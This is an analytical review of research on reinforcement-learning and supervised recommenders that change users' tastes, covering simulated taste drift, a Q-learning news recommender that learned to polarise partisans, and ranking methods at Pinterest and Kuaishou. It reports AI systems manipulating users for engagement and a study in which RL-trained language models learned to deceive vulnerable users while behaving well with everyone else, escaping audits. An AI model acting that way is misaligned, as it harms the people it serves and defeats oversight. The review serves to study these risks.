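Carroll and colleagues also used this measure as a penalty during training, subtracting a multiple of each $D$ from total engagement. If both multiples are one-third, the result is one-third of the sum of engagement judged by current tastes, by initial tastes and by random-feed tastes, so the penalised recommenders maximise that sum. Carroll and colleagues used the same sum to compare all four recommenders.

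| Picks judged by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender had the lowest sum without the penalty and the highest with it. Planning can help a recommender preserve users' tastes or shift them, so whether a long horizon is harmful depends on the objective. The short-horizon recommender can pick a slate that suits users' initial tastes now, but its training does not favour slates that prevent later drift, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour under the penalty as somewhat arbitrary. It still got more engagement with the penalty (6.20) than without it (5.71), because always making the best immediate pick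 does not maximise total engagement.

Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight. For the long-horizon recommender, engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which puts it below the ordinary short-horizon recommender. A company that had adopted reinforcement learning to raise engagement would be unlikely to consider that loss slight.

The ranking also depends on weighting the scores equally. The ordinary long-horizon recommender gets more engagement, so the ordinary short-horizon one has a higher sum only if each of the two safe-shift scores counts more than about 0.34 times as much as engagement. Penalised long-horizon training needs a weight of only about 0.19 to beat ordinary long-horizon training. The weights express how bad it is to change someone, which the simulation can't determine.

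With the penalised long-horizon recommender, users' picks suited their initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). This makes $D$ negative, at −0.93, though a real distance can't be negative. The users' tastes had still moved, but the recommender kept serving their initial tastes, and the objective rewarded this. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this *reward lock-in*, which kept Bob supplied with conspiracy content.

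### Learning the users from logs

So far, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers computed every score from the users' rules. A platform can't do either, since it sees only the slates it shows and the items users pick. Carroll and colleagues therefore tested whether a user model trained on such logs could replace the simulated users.

The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, trained a small transformer on 7,500 of them, and kept the rest to check it. In half of the trajectories, the recommender showed a randomly chosen narrow slate at each step. In the other half, it showed a mix of everything 80% of the time and a narrow slate otherwise. The transformer takes the slates and picks so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next taste. The known choice rule turns that distribution into a prediction of the next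 pick, and training adjusts the transformer to bring its predictions closer to the recorded picks.

To forecast the effect of an undeployed recommender, engineers let it choose a slate, draw a simulated pick from the model, add both to the history, and repeat. For the penalty, they also need to estimate how the same user's taste would have developed under random slates. A second model estimates the user's initial taste from later behaviour, and a third simulates how it would have developed from there.

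The model predicted tastes about as well as exact inference with full knowledge of the rules, and it reproduced the drift that random slates cause across the population. Reproducing the drift was fairly easy, since half of the training data came from a recommender that showed the full mix most of the time. Its estimates of how a particular user would have developed under random slates were less accurate.

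Carroll and colleagues gave the method the correct rule for how users choose, a large advantage that a platform wouldn't have. Different tastes can lead to the same picks under different rules, so no one can infer what people want from the logs without some assumption about how they choose. When the researchers supplied a somewhat wrong rule, the model still worked reasonably well, but its predictions of picks got worse. A platform could notice this and use it to improve the rule.

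They then trained long-horizon recommenders on the learned model and scored each one twice, once with the true users and once with the model.

| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Sum estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on true users, penalised | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the model, penalised | 15.52 | 15.15 |

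The learned model's estimates correctly separate the penalised recommenders from the others, which is encouraging because a company could train and check a safer recommender without first trying a harmful one on real people. But the model overestimates the scores of the recommenders that shifted their users most, and more than doubles the score of the worst one. Manipulative recommenders show sequences of slates that are rare in the logs, so the model has little data where accuracy matters most. For the unpenalised recommender trained on true users, the model puts engagement judged by random-feed tastes at 2.05, when the true figure is −1.09. That estimate is close to the ordinary short-horizon recommender's true score of 2.01. Carroll and colleagues did not run the short-horizon recommenders through the learned model, so the paper doesn't show that logs would reveal the difference between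 a short and a long horizon.

### A world in which changing people pays

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the set-up so that an RL system would act on its incentive to change tastes, and that real settings may not have this property. The experiment is therefore evidence that RL systems can act on this incentive, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Training takes less than 30 minutes on a 2020 laptop, so other researchers could easily test how far the result depends on the height of the 270° peak or on how fast tastes change.

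A theorem that Carroll and colleagues proved in 2024 gives a reason to expect the long-horizon result in other settings. It concerns a simplified person who has two possible sets of preferences and can switch permanently from the first to the second if the system takes a certain action. If the long-run average reward after the switch is at all higher than the best the system could get without it, a system that maximises total reward will cause the switch once its horizon is long enough. The theorem does not exactly cover the users on the circle, because they can drift back. It also does not establish how large the margin is for real people or how long the horizon must be, which are the two quantities that matter in practice.

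The simulated users must pick something from every slate, so they can't leave or ignore the feed. Carroll and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest letting users pick nothing. That could matter a great deal when comparing horizons. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh modelled people who click less when they notice their opinions drifting. A short-horizon recommender would not account for clicks lost later, but a long-horizon one would. It might therefore change users' opinions less, or just slowly enough to avoid the reaction. The simulation can't show which would happen.

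### Whether a random feed is neutral

Half of the penalty rests on the assumption that tastes under random slates show how a person would have changed naturally. Carroll and colleagues' original ideal was a person who can see and weigh all the available content and fully controls how their own tastes develop. Since no data on such a person exist, they used random slates instead, which at least prevent the recommender from choosing what to show.

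Random slates also influence users. In the simulation they move people from 130° towards 80°, a region where picks are less random than in the surrounding regions. The "natural" path thus also leads users to where they are easier to please, and the penalty allows this. On a real platform, a random feed would reflect the catalogue, which is whatever creators chose to upload, often with the existing ranker in mind. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite earlier research in which people followed recommendations closely even when they were random.

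Recent economic theory gives another reason to doubt that the preferences people form under a random feed are their natural ones. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) treats consumption as the data from which people work out what they like, so whether they discover their preferences depends on the pattern of exposure. They learn from varied exposure, and they learn most by trying one good at a time. When goods always come together, people learn little and can keep mistaken beliefs about their own tastes. On this view, a random feed is one of many ways to structure a person's experience.

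Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to comparing preference shifts with a causal baseline. They find the reasoning behind the penalty promising but its execution lacking, because some people welcome a change in taste that a recommender causes. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so he would welcome a feed that changed his taste, but the penalty would count the change as a deviation. Ashton and Franklin argue that designers can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones only by learning people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. They suggest that a recommender could warn people about the likely effect of an item before showing it, as film ratings do, and ask whether they agree. They also admit that a system could respond by trying to change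 the meta-preferences instead.

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues offers a way to avoid judging which shifts are legitimate. A recommender would be acceptable only if its results were at least as good as those of doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This rule allows a shift if the person would approve of it both before and after. It is so strict that in many situations doing nothing may be the only policy that passes. It also needs a definition of doing nothing, which for a feed leads back to the problem of the random slate.

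### Looking for the same shifts in real people

Carroll and colleagues hoped that others would apply their method to real logs. The recent work falls short of that, mostly because ordinary logs make it hard to tell a changed taste from a stable one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, describes this as an old problem in the economics of demand. If someone who watched a crime series last month is watching another now, the first may have given them the taste, or they may have liked crime series all along. The standard remedy is to let people's underlying tastes differ widely in a statistical model, then look for an additional effect of past choices. Telling the two apart was easier in the simulated logs because their slates were largely random, whereas a real ranker shows crime series mainly to people who already like them.

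Users' stated preferences could help show whether recommenders change what users want, if platforms kept a history of them. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examines a mobile news app that asks every new user which topics they prefer and lets them change their answers later. Its data cover the first six months of 2026 and include 1,583 user profiles, but the app stored only each user's latest answers, so we can't tell from them whether readers changed their minds after months of personalised news.

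*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which a large short-video platform tried to persuade people to go to bed. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores, for a randomly selected group of users, of videos in which celebrities reminded viewers to sleep. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

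Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting increase after a brief exposure to the recommender, although it looks just like a preference shift. They argue that many of these people already liked celebrity videos, but the system had rarely shown them any and so had little data on their interest. The campaign supplied that data, and the next version of the ranker showed more such videos. As evidence, they cite changes in which categories the platform showed, how often users responded to them, and differences between users who had seen much or little of this content before. The evidence fits their account but doesn't exclude some change in taste as well. To measure that, the platform would have to show both groups the same videos in the same positions after the campaign and compare their responses.

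Audits with test accounts measure only changes in what the recommender shows, because the accounts have no tastes to change. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) gave accounts preset interests in polarising subjects and recorded what TikTok showed them. For some subjects, matching videos grew to between 60% and 80% of the feed after the first day. The effect was weaker for climate change, vaccines and the flat Earth.

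Other researchers have built richer simulated users. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) divides the models into those based on theories from psychology or from research on how opinions spread, and those that learn from data, as Carroll's team's model does. The newest learned models are larger and often built for a different purpose. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a model of user engagement and uses its predictions as rewards for a recommender. The researchers tested the model by changing five-star ratings to one-star ratings in the histories of people with strong tastes, and the predicted interest in related items fell sharply. They also compared recommenders by the total reward each earned over ten rounds with the model acting as the user. They caution that the model is a useful but imperfect stand-in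 for real reactions. Carroll and colleagues wanted a learned user model so that designers could see a harmful shift before deployment, but a model of the same kind can also be used to train a recommender to pursue engagement over a longer horizon.

Some simulations now use language models as the users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a fixed base profile and a second profile that changes as the language model periodically reflects on all its past choices. Tastes can therefore develop without a formula like the one for drift on the circle. It is hard to establish that these simulated users change in the way people do. *SimUSER* (2025) provides some evidence on a related question. Choosing a real recommender's settings with language-model users led to higher engagement and satisfaction than choosing them by the usual offline accuracy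 score, which did no better than the existing system. A simulator can pass that test by predicting what people enjoy now, even if it is wrong about what the feed will lead them to enjoy later.

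## A simulated news recommender that learned to polarise its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans also trained a recommender with a long horizon, but they gave their simulated users political views. The system learned to show partisans articles from the other side, because in the simulation this made them more interested in articles from their own side. The paper first appeared in 2021, and the final version in 2023.

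### When tampering is learnable and when a system exploits it

They define user tampering in two stages, because a path in their causal diagram only shows that an incentive is possible. It is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's interests and some change in them would raise its expected reward. A system *exploits* it if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on the user's interests. A difference in a single state is enough:

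$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s) \text{ for some state } s,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy it learned and $\pi'$ is the policy from the other world. The two terms correspond roughly to what Krueger's team called revealed and pursued incentives.

The second definition doesn't depend on what a system intends. With a simulator, an engineer could switch off the effect on users, train the system again and compare the results. But the definition also covers changes that most people would welcome. If clickbait reduces readers' trust in a feed, as in the example from Carroll's team, a long-horizon system would learn to show less of it. The system would show more if recommendations could not affect trust, so by this definition showing less clickbait counts as exploiting tampering. Two training runs of the same learner would probably also differ in some rarely visited state, so in practice the test needs a margin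 for noise.

### Thirty articles and five users

In each episode, the system recommends 30 political articles to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each episode in training starts with one of five users, picked at random:

| User | Clicks on left | Clicks on centre | Clicks on right | Expected clicks from 30 articles by the favourite source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
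| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 9 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 12 |

The last column assumes that the user's tastes never change, but in the simulation they can. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that is above 1 on average. Left-wing articles have the corresponding effect on right-wing users, and the centrist's tastes stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Evans cap the probability at 0.75, a limit they call arbitrary, because they thought it unrealistic for anyone to click on everything from their own side. The formula in the paper's appendix has a cap of 1 instead, which would let the recommender gain more from polarising users.

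Each click earns a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last article counts about 97% as much as a click on the first. The system never observes the user's type or click probabilities. It sees only how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of those the user clicked on, six counts in all. Thirty recommendations allow about 1.9 million sets of counts, few enough for a table to hold a separate estimate for every action in each. This is ordinary Q-learning. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, but the team chose the ordinary version because it provably converges towards the best policy.

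### Profile, polarise, satisfy

After training, the team ran 10,000 episodes with each user and recorded how often the system chose each source at each step. With the two left-wing users it went through three phases:

1. In about the first quarter of the episode, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users click on only one time in ten.
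3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the users were now much more likely to click on.

The recommender polarised right-wing users in the opposite direction. It could not polarise the centrist, and mainly recommended articles that the centrist already liked.

Polarising comes early in the episode, when enough articles remain to make up for the clicks it loses. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article first loses 0.3 expected clicks, but it raises the chance of a click on each of the 29 articles that follow. Total expected clicks rise if each exposure raises that chance by more than about 2.6%, since 0.4 × 0.026 × 29 is about 0.3.

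The profiling phase may be less of a drawback than it seems. Each user's record is empty at the start, so the system has to begin the same way with everyone. Any left-wing articles it shows at this stage also start to polarise the right-wing users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested the system on four users who were not in its training, two of them extreme partisans and two of them what the paper calls anti-centrist. The same three phases appeared. This shows that the system responds to a pattern of clicks and has not just memorised the five users it was trained on. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of people, because the new users followed the same polarisation rule, and the system could already have estimates for the click records they produced.

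### A crude policy that earned about as much

The team compared the Q-learning system with a much simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then always showed the source with the highest average reward so far. The simpler policy earned similar rewards. Even so, the team retrained the Q-learning system several times, and it converged on polarising its users each time, with small variations.

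Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a safe policy of about equal value existed and that training did not produce it. This is true under their second definition, because the crude policy would follow the same rule if recommendations had no effect on anybody. But it still polarises people, because ten random articles include about three from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans partly acknowledge this when they say that such policies may make a handful of polarising recommendations by chance.

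An invented figure shows how much this can matter. Suppose each exposure to the other side multiplies the strong-left user's probability of clicking on their own side by 1.1, so that seven exposures bring it from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. The expected clicks over 30 articles are then:

| Policy | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| Seven articles to profile the user, then left-wing articles | 11.0 |
| Left-wing articles throughout, with the user's type known in advance | 12.0 |
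| Ten random articles, then left-wing articles | 13.3 |
| Seven articles to profile the user, seven right-wing articles, then left-wing articles | 14.5 |

The profiling articles here are half left-wing and half centrist. The random opening beats a policy that knows the user's type and never polarises them, because the accidental exposures raise the user's click probability to about 0.56. The similar rewards in the paper therefore suggest that deliberate polarisation gained little more than accidental polarisation, not that polarising gains nothing.

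Freitas-Groff doubted that the gain from changing people would be large enough to matter, and the extra gain from planning was small here. But Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated value, however narrow the lead, so a small gain is enough for it to learn a manipulative policy given enough training, and a simulator can supply as many episodes as training needs. Suppose that on a real platform a manipulative policy gained a tenth of a click per 30 articles, while totals varied between users with a standard deviation of 2.5 clicks. A comparison with about 10,000 users in each group would usually detect the difference, and large platforms have far more users than that. Discovering the policy would be harder, because the system would have to try whole runs of unpopular articles.

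A small gain also means that a platform would lose little if the tactic were banned. This fits poorly with the 2021 version of the paper, which concluded that a media recommender built only with RL is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable. If a policy that never plans ahead earns about as much, a platform could give up planning and stay in business, at least in this simulation.

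### What the polarisation rule assumes

The tactic works only because opposing articles push people towards their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from a 2018 field study by Christopher Bail and colleagues. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) compares that study with a 2021 experiment by Levy, which encouraged Facebook users to "like" partisan news outlets and found that exposure to opposing views *reduced* polarisation. Sparr reconciles them by noting that Bail's team measured how far apart people's opinions were, while Levy measured how much they disliked the other side. The simulation changes a third quantity, the probability of clicking on an article.

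The rule also applies whenever the system shows an opposing article, whether or not the user clicks on it. In the models by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, only articles that users click on pull their opinions. Under that assumption, a strong-left user would be affected by about one in ten of the right-wing articles shown. With the factor of 1.1, each showing would then raise their click probability by only 1% on average. That is well below the 2.6% needed to make the tactic worthwhile, so the polarising phase should disappear. Real people can react to a headline without opening the article, so the real effect probably lies between these two assumptions.

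Other models assume that people become extreme by seeing more of what they already agree with. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a recommender that matches each user's current opinion drives simulated users towards the extremes. More varied recommendations prevent this but reduce engagement somewhat. In *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023), Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee ran simulations based on 40,000 annotated news articles and found that users soon saw more extreme content as the recommender evolved. Calibration, a method of adjusting the recommendations, slowed this polarisation but did not stop it.

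The choice between these assumptions determines which kind of recommender looks dangerous. Under the rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans, a next-item ranker with an accurate estimate of the strong-left user's tastes would show them only left-wing articles, and their click probabilities would never change. Only a system with a longer horizon would have an incentive to show them the other side. If agreeable articles instead make people extreme, the same ranker would polarise everyone without any incentive to do so.

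### Longer episodes, deep learning and richer users

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their simulation as highly abstract compared with an industrial recommender. They suggest adding more sources, including non-political ones, and running longer episodes. They also suggest giving the simulated users more complex views that can change for outside reasons, and making the effects on users closer to what studies of real people find. They want the experiment repeated with deep Q-learning, which they say most large RL recommenders use.

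Of these extensions, longer episodes would strengthen the incentive. With 300 articles instead of 30, the first opposing article would be worth showing if it raised the strong-left user's click probability by about 0.25%. Outside influences would weaken the incentive if they undid the change in the user's preferences before the system could benefit from it.

Sparr's master's thesis comes close to the experiment they wanted, though its users follow different rules. He trained deep Q-networks on episodes of up to 500 recommendations. A user's belief is a point between −1 (left) and 1 (right), content close to it pulls it closer, and distant content pushes it away. Users trust the feed more as they click, and they may leave if they get too little that interests them. He tested each system on the same 1,000 users:

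| System | Share of recommendations clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Hand-written rule that explores, then repeats the best category | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Rewarded for any click | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Rewarded only for clicks on far-left or far-right content | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Rewarded only for clicks on moderate content | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The system rewarded for any click did not learn to push users to the extremes. On average it changed beliefs little, mostly gathering users into two clusters near −0.5 and 0.25. Sparr says this is expected because the system had no incentive to shift preferences. But its reward included later clicks, so it could have learned to shift preferences if that had earned more of them. A likelier reason is that it had little to gain from polarising users. In this simulation, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the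 article and the user's belief, so extreme users are no easier to please than moderate ones. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, by contrast, polarised users click more often.

Sparr mainly studied deliberate manipulation, in which an operator chooses a reward that favours certain beliefs. The system rewarded for clicks on extreme content first built moderate users' trust by showing them content close to their views, then showed them more extreme content. Most users ended up at one extreme or the other, although about half of the centrists left the system. Its click rate was one percentage point lower than that of the system rewarded for any click.

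The long-horizon recommender that Carroll's team trained on the circle also used deep RL, and it learned to shift tastes. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulated networks of 100 users played by language models and found that recommendations raised polarisation by 0.05 to 0.12 on its measure, compared with contact only between neighbours. Recommendations also gave users more to read, and the gap narrowed once the researchers matched the amount. The system in Kasirzadeh and Evans could not have gained by showing users more, because every policy showed exactly 30 articles.

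The closest parallel to the profiling phase comes from chatbots. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used RL to train language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The polarising recommender would be similarly hard to catch, because an auditor testing it with centrist accounts would see it recommend what those accounts already liked.

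## Supervised rankers trained on later outcomes and chosen by long experiments

In the experiments by Carroll's team and by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the recommenders that learned to shift simulated users had long horizons because the researchers trained them with reinforcement learning. A ranker can also acquire a longer horizon without reinforcement learning. Engineers can train a supervised model to predict something that happens hours or days after a recommendation, and a company can choose between finished rankers by testing each on a separate group of users for weeks. Pinterest and Kuaishou have published accounts of rankers that they built and tested along these lines.

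### What a delayed label rewards

A delayed label is a training target that the platform records some time after the recommendation, such as whether the user came back within seven days. The model is trained the same way as on clicks, but to predict returns accurately it has to account for any effect an item has on the user during those seven days. A ranker that shows the item with the highest prediction therefore chooses partly for that effect. It has no incentive to change the user in ways that only affect returns after the seventh day.

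Suppose a ranker for the two-genre user is trained on logs from a system that picked genres at random, and the label is the number of clicks on the present item and the next three. A first showing of A then brings 1.85 clicks on average and a first showing of B brings 1.95, so the ranker prefers B even though B gets 0.2 fewer clicks on the present item. If the label counted only the present item and the next two, the genres would tie.

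The result depends on what the old system showed next. If it always went back to A after showing B to explore, the count is 2.0 for A and 1.8 for B, and the new ranker keeps showing A. Nobody in those logs saw B often enough to benefit from acquiring the taste. A delayed label credits an item with its later effects under the old system's choices, whereas an RL system can also learn what to show afterwards.

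Predicting a later outcome also differs from causing it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that regular users return within a week 90% of the time and occasional users 30% of the time, and that the model's inputs don't distinguish them. Video X has no effect on whether people return, but 80% of its viewers were regular users. Video Y raises everyone's chance of returning by ten percentage points, but 80% of its viewers were occasional users. In the log, 78% of X's viewers returned and 52% of Y's did, so the ranker places X higher. If the inputs did distinguish the two kinds of user, the model would compare 90% with 100% for regular users and 30% with 40% for occasional users, and the ranker would place Y higher for both. Training on a delayed label can therefore respond to a ranker's effect on users only to the extent that the model can separate that effect from differences in who saw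 each item.

### Pinterest's revisit label

Pinterest users save images, called Pins, to their profiles. Tapping a Pin opens a page of related Pins, and these pages account for around half of the site's traffic. The ranker for these pages resembles X's. It predicts the probability of several actions (tapping a Pin, saving it, clicking through to the website it came from, and staying there for more than 35 seconds) and adds up these probabilities with fixed weights. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, added the probability that the user will save the Pin and later go back to it.

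The team built the label by matching each save with the user's later activity on their own profile. A saved Pin counts as revisited if the user scrolled past it there on the same day, or tapped it there on the same day or any of the next six. Same-day scrolls amount to 25.8% of the number of saves, same-day taps to 4.7%, and taps over all seven days to 9%, so taps on later days amount to about 4.3%. Although the window is a week long, at least six in seven of the positive labels probably record activity on the day of the save.

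The best results in offline tests came from giving the new prediction a weight 1.27 times that of a save. Pinterest then ran the ranker against the existing one from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group:

| Measure | Change in actions per user | Change in number of users doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Saves | +0.94% | +0.64% |
| Same-day taps on saved Pins | +0.95% | +1.17% |
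| Taps on saved Pins within seven days | +1.18% | +1.42% |
| Total time spent | +0.39% | +0.01% (not significant) |
| Active users | +0.10% | +0.08% |

Most of the rise in revisits came from people saving more. Saves rose by 0.94% and taps within seven days by 1.18%, so taps per save rose by only about 0.24%. Same-day taps per save hardly changed.

The label limits what the ranker can gain from changing what a user wants. It counts a return to the *same* Pin, so a recommendation that gave a user a lasting interest in gardening would get credit if they reopened that Pin, but none for the gardening Pins they saved the following week. The ranker did change the mix of what people saved. Saves rose most in topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, where the model predicted the most revisits, and tended to fall in finance, health and quotations. This could have happened without any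 change in taste, since the ranker may simply have supplied more of what people already liked to revisit.

Jiang and colleagues chose revisits because users who went back to a saved Pin sooner were active on more days in the following month, but they note that active users may simply come back sooner. The A/B test is better evidence because it assigned users to the new ranker at random. It shows that the full set of changes slightly raised the number of active users, but not that revisits were the reason.

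### Rewards from the rest of the session

A year after that test, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, described a broader method at Pinterest. One of its labels adds up what the user does after opening a recommended Pin, until the session ends:

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n$$

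Here $r_i$ is the value of the $i$-th later action, which is positive if the user saves, downloads or screenshots a Pin. RL maximises this discounted sum, but the ranker only learns to predict it from recorded sessions, so Pinterest avoids the RL training that Wang's team considers hard to run across a large site. The horizon is the session, so a Pin that leads someone through a chain of related Pins gets credit for everything they save on the way, including saves made because an earlier Pin interested them in the subject.

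To choose what to reward, the team looked for behaviour that precedes a lasting return. Of users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% were active on at least three days in each of the next two. A statistical model that predicted these cases from one day's behaviour was moderately accurate. Given one user who became active and one who did not, it would rank the first higher 65–70% of the time.

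Whether some proxies predicted more or less later activity depended on what the team controlled for. Clicks on Pins were positively associated with later activity when the team compared each day with the user's own history, but negatively once they also controlled for how many Pins the user had seen. The same reversal occurred for light browsing over many subjects. Saves and long chains of related Pins stayed positive under both comparisons. The team also found that users returned a median of about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. They call this evidence observational, not causal, and users who were already keen would produce the same pattern.

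Another of Pinterest's rewards comes close to explicitly favoring recommendations that broaden people's interests. The team represents each user's past interests as clusters and treats a Pin as a *new use case* if it is unlike all of them. In training, an engagement with such a Pin counts double. In the live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more use cases rose by 0.18%, and saves on the home feed rose by 0.42%.

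This label has a short horizon, since it records only whether the user engages with an unfamiliar Pin now. The long-term part comes from the designers, who believe that people with more uses for Pinterest stay longer and set the weights to reflect that belief. A ranker can thus promote a change in users because its engineers value the change, even though nothing in the training data shows that it has a long-term benefit. The experiment doesn't show whether these users acquired new interests or already had some that Pinterest had not yet discovered.

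### Kuaishou's list scoring

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users, sends videos to the phone in lists. For each list, one part of the system proposes about 70 candidate lists and another, the evaluator, picks the one to show. Pu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIM*, built an evaluator that predicts how far down the list the user will get. For each position $t$ it estimates a reward $r_t$, such as watch time, for a user who gets that far, and the probability $q_t$ that the user goes on to the next video. The value of a list of $T$ videos is

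$$V = r_1 + q_1 r_2 + q_1 q_2 r_3 + \dots + (q_1 q_2 \cdots q_{T-1})\, r_T.$$

Suppose one video holds viewers for 20 seconds but 30% of them then leave, while another holds them for 10 seconds and 5% leave. Showing the 20-second video first gives an average of 20 + 0.7 × 10, or 27 seconds per viewer. Showing the 10-second video first gives 10 + 0.95 × 20, or 29 seconds. A next-item ranker would show the 20-second video first and lose two seconds of average viewing time.

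The training labels come from whole sessions. For every position a user reached, the log records the reward and whether the user continued, including to another list. The live score covers only the current list. It leaves out $q_T$, the probability of continuing past the last video, even though the model learns to estimate it, so a list gets no credit for leaving people eager for the next one. Like the learner that picked whole sequences in the panda example, the evaluator can gain from a change in the user only if the change takes hold within one list.

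Kuaishou tested the new evaluator for seven days on 5% of its traffic, against an older one that already accounted for users leaving early. Time in the app rose by 0.351% (95% confidence interval 0.27% to 0.42%), or about 25 seconds for someone who spends two hours a day there. A measure of seven-day retention rose by 0.048% (95% interval 0.01% to 0.09%). Retention was not among the training labels, so this gain doesn't show that the evaluator learned to plan for it. People may come back more often because the lists suit them better.

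### Experiments that choose the ranker

Retention can still shape such a ranker when the company chooses which version to keep. An A/B test gives each version to a random group of users and compares the results. If users stay in the same group for weeks, the test acts as an outer loop, like population-based training in the experiments by Krueger's team, even if the ranker itself is entirely short-sighted.

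At Pinterest, for example, Wang's team added a penalty for Pins that users open and abandon within a second. Results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period retention and engagement fell among less active users. The team lowered the threshold to half a second for those users, retuned the weight, and ran the new version for a month, after which the trends were positive for everyone. The team chose between the two penalties based on what users did over weeks, although each label covered only a moment.

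The weights in a scoring formula are especially open to this kind of selection, because gradient training does not set them. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (2019) describes how Facebook tuned the "value model" for its News Feed, the rules and weights that turn predicted reactions into a ranking. Some of its terms represented short-term signals that the engineers expected to improve long-term outcomes, which they could measure only in live experiments. Facebook's *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests* (2018) reports that each experiment might take a week or longer, so the company used a statistical method that finds good settings in few trials. Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting, Fast and Slow*, still list tuning ranking policies as a standard use of A/B tests at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and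 say that decision-makers generally want to optimise long-term effects.

### Measuring how users change

Two versions can differ because one of them serves people better from the start, or because it changes how people respond. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, separate the two in the formula

$$\text{LTE} = \tau + \lim_{t \to \infty} \delta_t,$$

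where LTE is the long-term effect of the new version, $\tau$ is its effect on a user's first day, and $\delta_t$ is the further change after $t$ days of exposure. Experimenters call $\delta_t$ *user learning*. It includes a novelty effect, which wears off, and a primacy effect, which Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe as growing engagement with something new.

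A hypothetical version might lose 1% of viewing on the first day but gain 3% as its users adapt, for a long-term effect of +2%. It would fail a one-day test but win a three-month test, just as showing genre B loses at first and gains later.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured user learning in its search advertising, including whether seeing poor ads makes people less inclined to click on later ones, an effect called ads blindness. Comparing users who see a new version with those who don't during the experiment doesn't measure this learning, because the new version's immediate effect is usually much larger and changes with the season and with other updates.

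One solution is to give both groups the same version after the experiment ends. Any remaining difference must come from what the users had seen before. This result arrives only after several months, so the team added another group that also received the new version, but whose members Google drew afresh every day from a large pool of users on the old one. Comparing this group with users who had been on the new version for weeks measured learning as it happened, because both saw the same system on any given day.

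This daily redrawing uses the same device as context swapping, but Krueger's team rotated learners to keep them from benefiting from users they had changed, while Google rotated users to measure how much those in the fixed group had changed. If a platform selected rankers only by comparing the redrawn group with the old version, the score would largely leave out user learning, which selecting by the fixed group would include.

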